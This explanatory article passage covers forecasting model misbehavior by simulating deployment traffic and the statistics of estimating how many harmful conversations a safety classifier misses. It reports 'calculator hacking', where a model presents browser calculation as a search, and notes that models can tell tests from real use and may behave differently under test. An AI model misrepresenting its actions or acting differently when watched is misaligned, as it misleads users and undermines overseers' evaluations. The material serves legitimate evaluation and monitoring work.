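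The largest prediction error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, not to changes in what users asked.

Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, also provides the best argument for random samples. In a retrospective test, an automated audit of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations found the behavior, so OpenAI could have discovered it before release even if no one had thought to test for it. However, this is only one case, and the behavior was fairly common.

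Ordinary conversations also have the advantage of looking less like tests than specially written prompts do. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the traditional test runs as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, traditional tests will give misleading failure rates even if their prompts are otherwise representative.

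However, the sample isn't quite random, because it excludes temporary chats, business customers, conversations with attached files, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Someone planning a crime might well choose a temporary chat, so the sample could underrepresent the most deliberate misuse.

Outsiders have no access to OpenAI's traffic, so the team also made forecasts from 100,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The WildChat forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. They are useful to someone without private data, but far from reliable.

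OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. To measure such failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the resulting bias, as in importance sampling.

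### The cost of finding what a classifier misses

The classifier that flagged 5,000 of a million conversations caught 120 of the 200 harmful ones. Reviewers can find those 120 by reading the flagged conversations. To find the other 80, they have to search the 995,000 unflagged conversations, where only about one in 12,400 is harmful.

Reading a random sample of 10,000 of these conversations, at two minutes each, would take one person about eight working weeks. That person would find 0.8 harmful conversations on average, with a 45% chance of finding none and a 36% chance of finding exactly one.

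Finding none doesn't mean that the classifier missed nothing. If it missed m harmful conversations, the chance that the sample contains none of them is approximately

e^(−10,000m / 995,000).

The probability of a clean sample falls to 5% when m, the number of missed cases, is about 300, so a clean sample is still reasonably compatible with nearly 300 missed cases. The classifier's true catch rate is 60%, but from a clean sample the reviewers can conclude only that it is between 29% (120 of 420) and 100%. If they find one harmful conversation, their best estimate is about 100 missed cases, and the upper limit rises to about 470.

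Reviewers would need to find about 25 missed cases to estimate the total number with a typical error of 20%. Finding that many would require reading about 311,000 conversations, which would take one person about five years of full-time work.

Reviewers can better estimate the number of missed cases with the same 10,000 checks by using the classifier's scores. Suppose the 20,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores contain 60 missed cases, and the other 975,000 contain 20. The reviewers read 2,000 randomly chosen conversations from the high-scoring group and 8,000 from the rest. In the estimate, each harmful conversation they find in the high-scoring group counts as ten, and each one they find in the rest counts as about 122.

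On average, they will find six harmful conversations in the high-scoring group, which gives an estimate of 60 missed cases there. The typical error of the estimated total falls from 89 to 54. A completely random check would need about 27,000 conversations to reduce the error to 54.

The six cases also show that a clean sample does not mean the classifier caught every harmful conversation. Allowing for chance, they imply that the high-scoring group contains roughly 20 to 130 missed cases, so the classifier probably catches no more than 86% of harmful conversations. Reviewers can use the six as training examples, whereas a random check would probably have found one or none.

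The scores are much less useful for finding harmful conversations to which the classifier gives very low scores. The reviewers now read only 8,000 of the low-scoring conversations, and if they find nothing harmful, that group could still contain up to about 365 missed cases. Moving more of the checks to high-scoring conversations would raise that number further.

A language model can reduce the time people spend reading by screening far more conversations than they could, as OpenAI's graders already do. Suppose a company uses one to screen the 311,000 conversations needed for the more accurate estimate. If it finds all 25 harmful conversations and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless ones, people have to check only about 336 conversations, which takes 11 hours instead of five years.

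The accuracy of that estimate depends on the grader's catch rate. If the company trained the grader on conversations that the original classifier had flagged, both may miss the same cases. User reports or Clio's clusters would be more independent of the classifier, so the company could compare them with the classifier's flags to estimate the missed cases, as with two crash triggers. The estimate would still leave out a rare kind of request that the classifier misses, users don't report, and Clio drops because it falls below the minimum cluster size.
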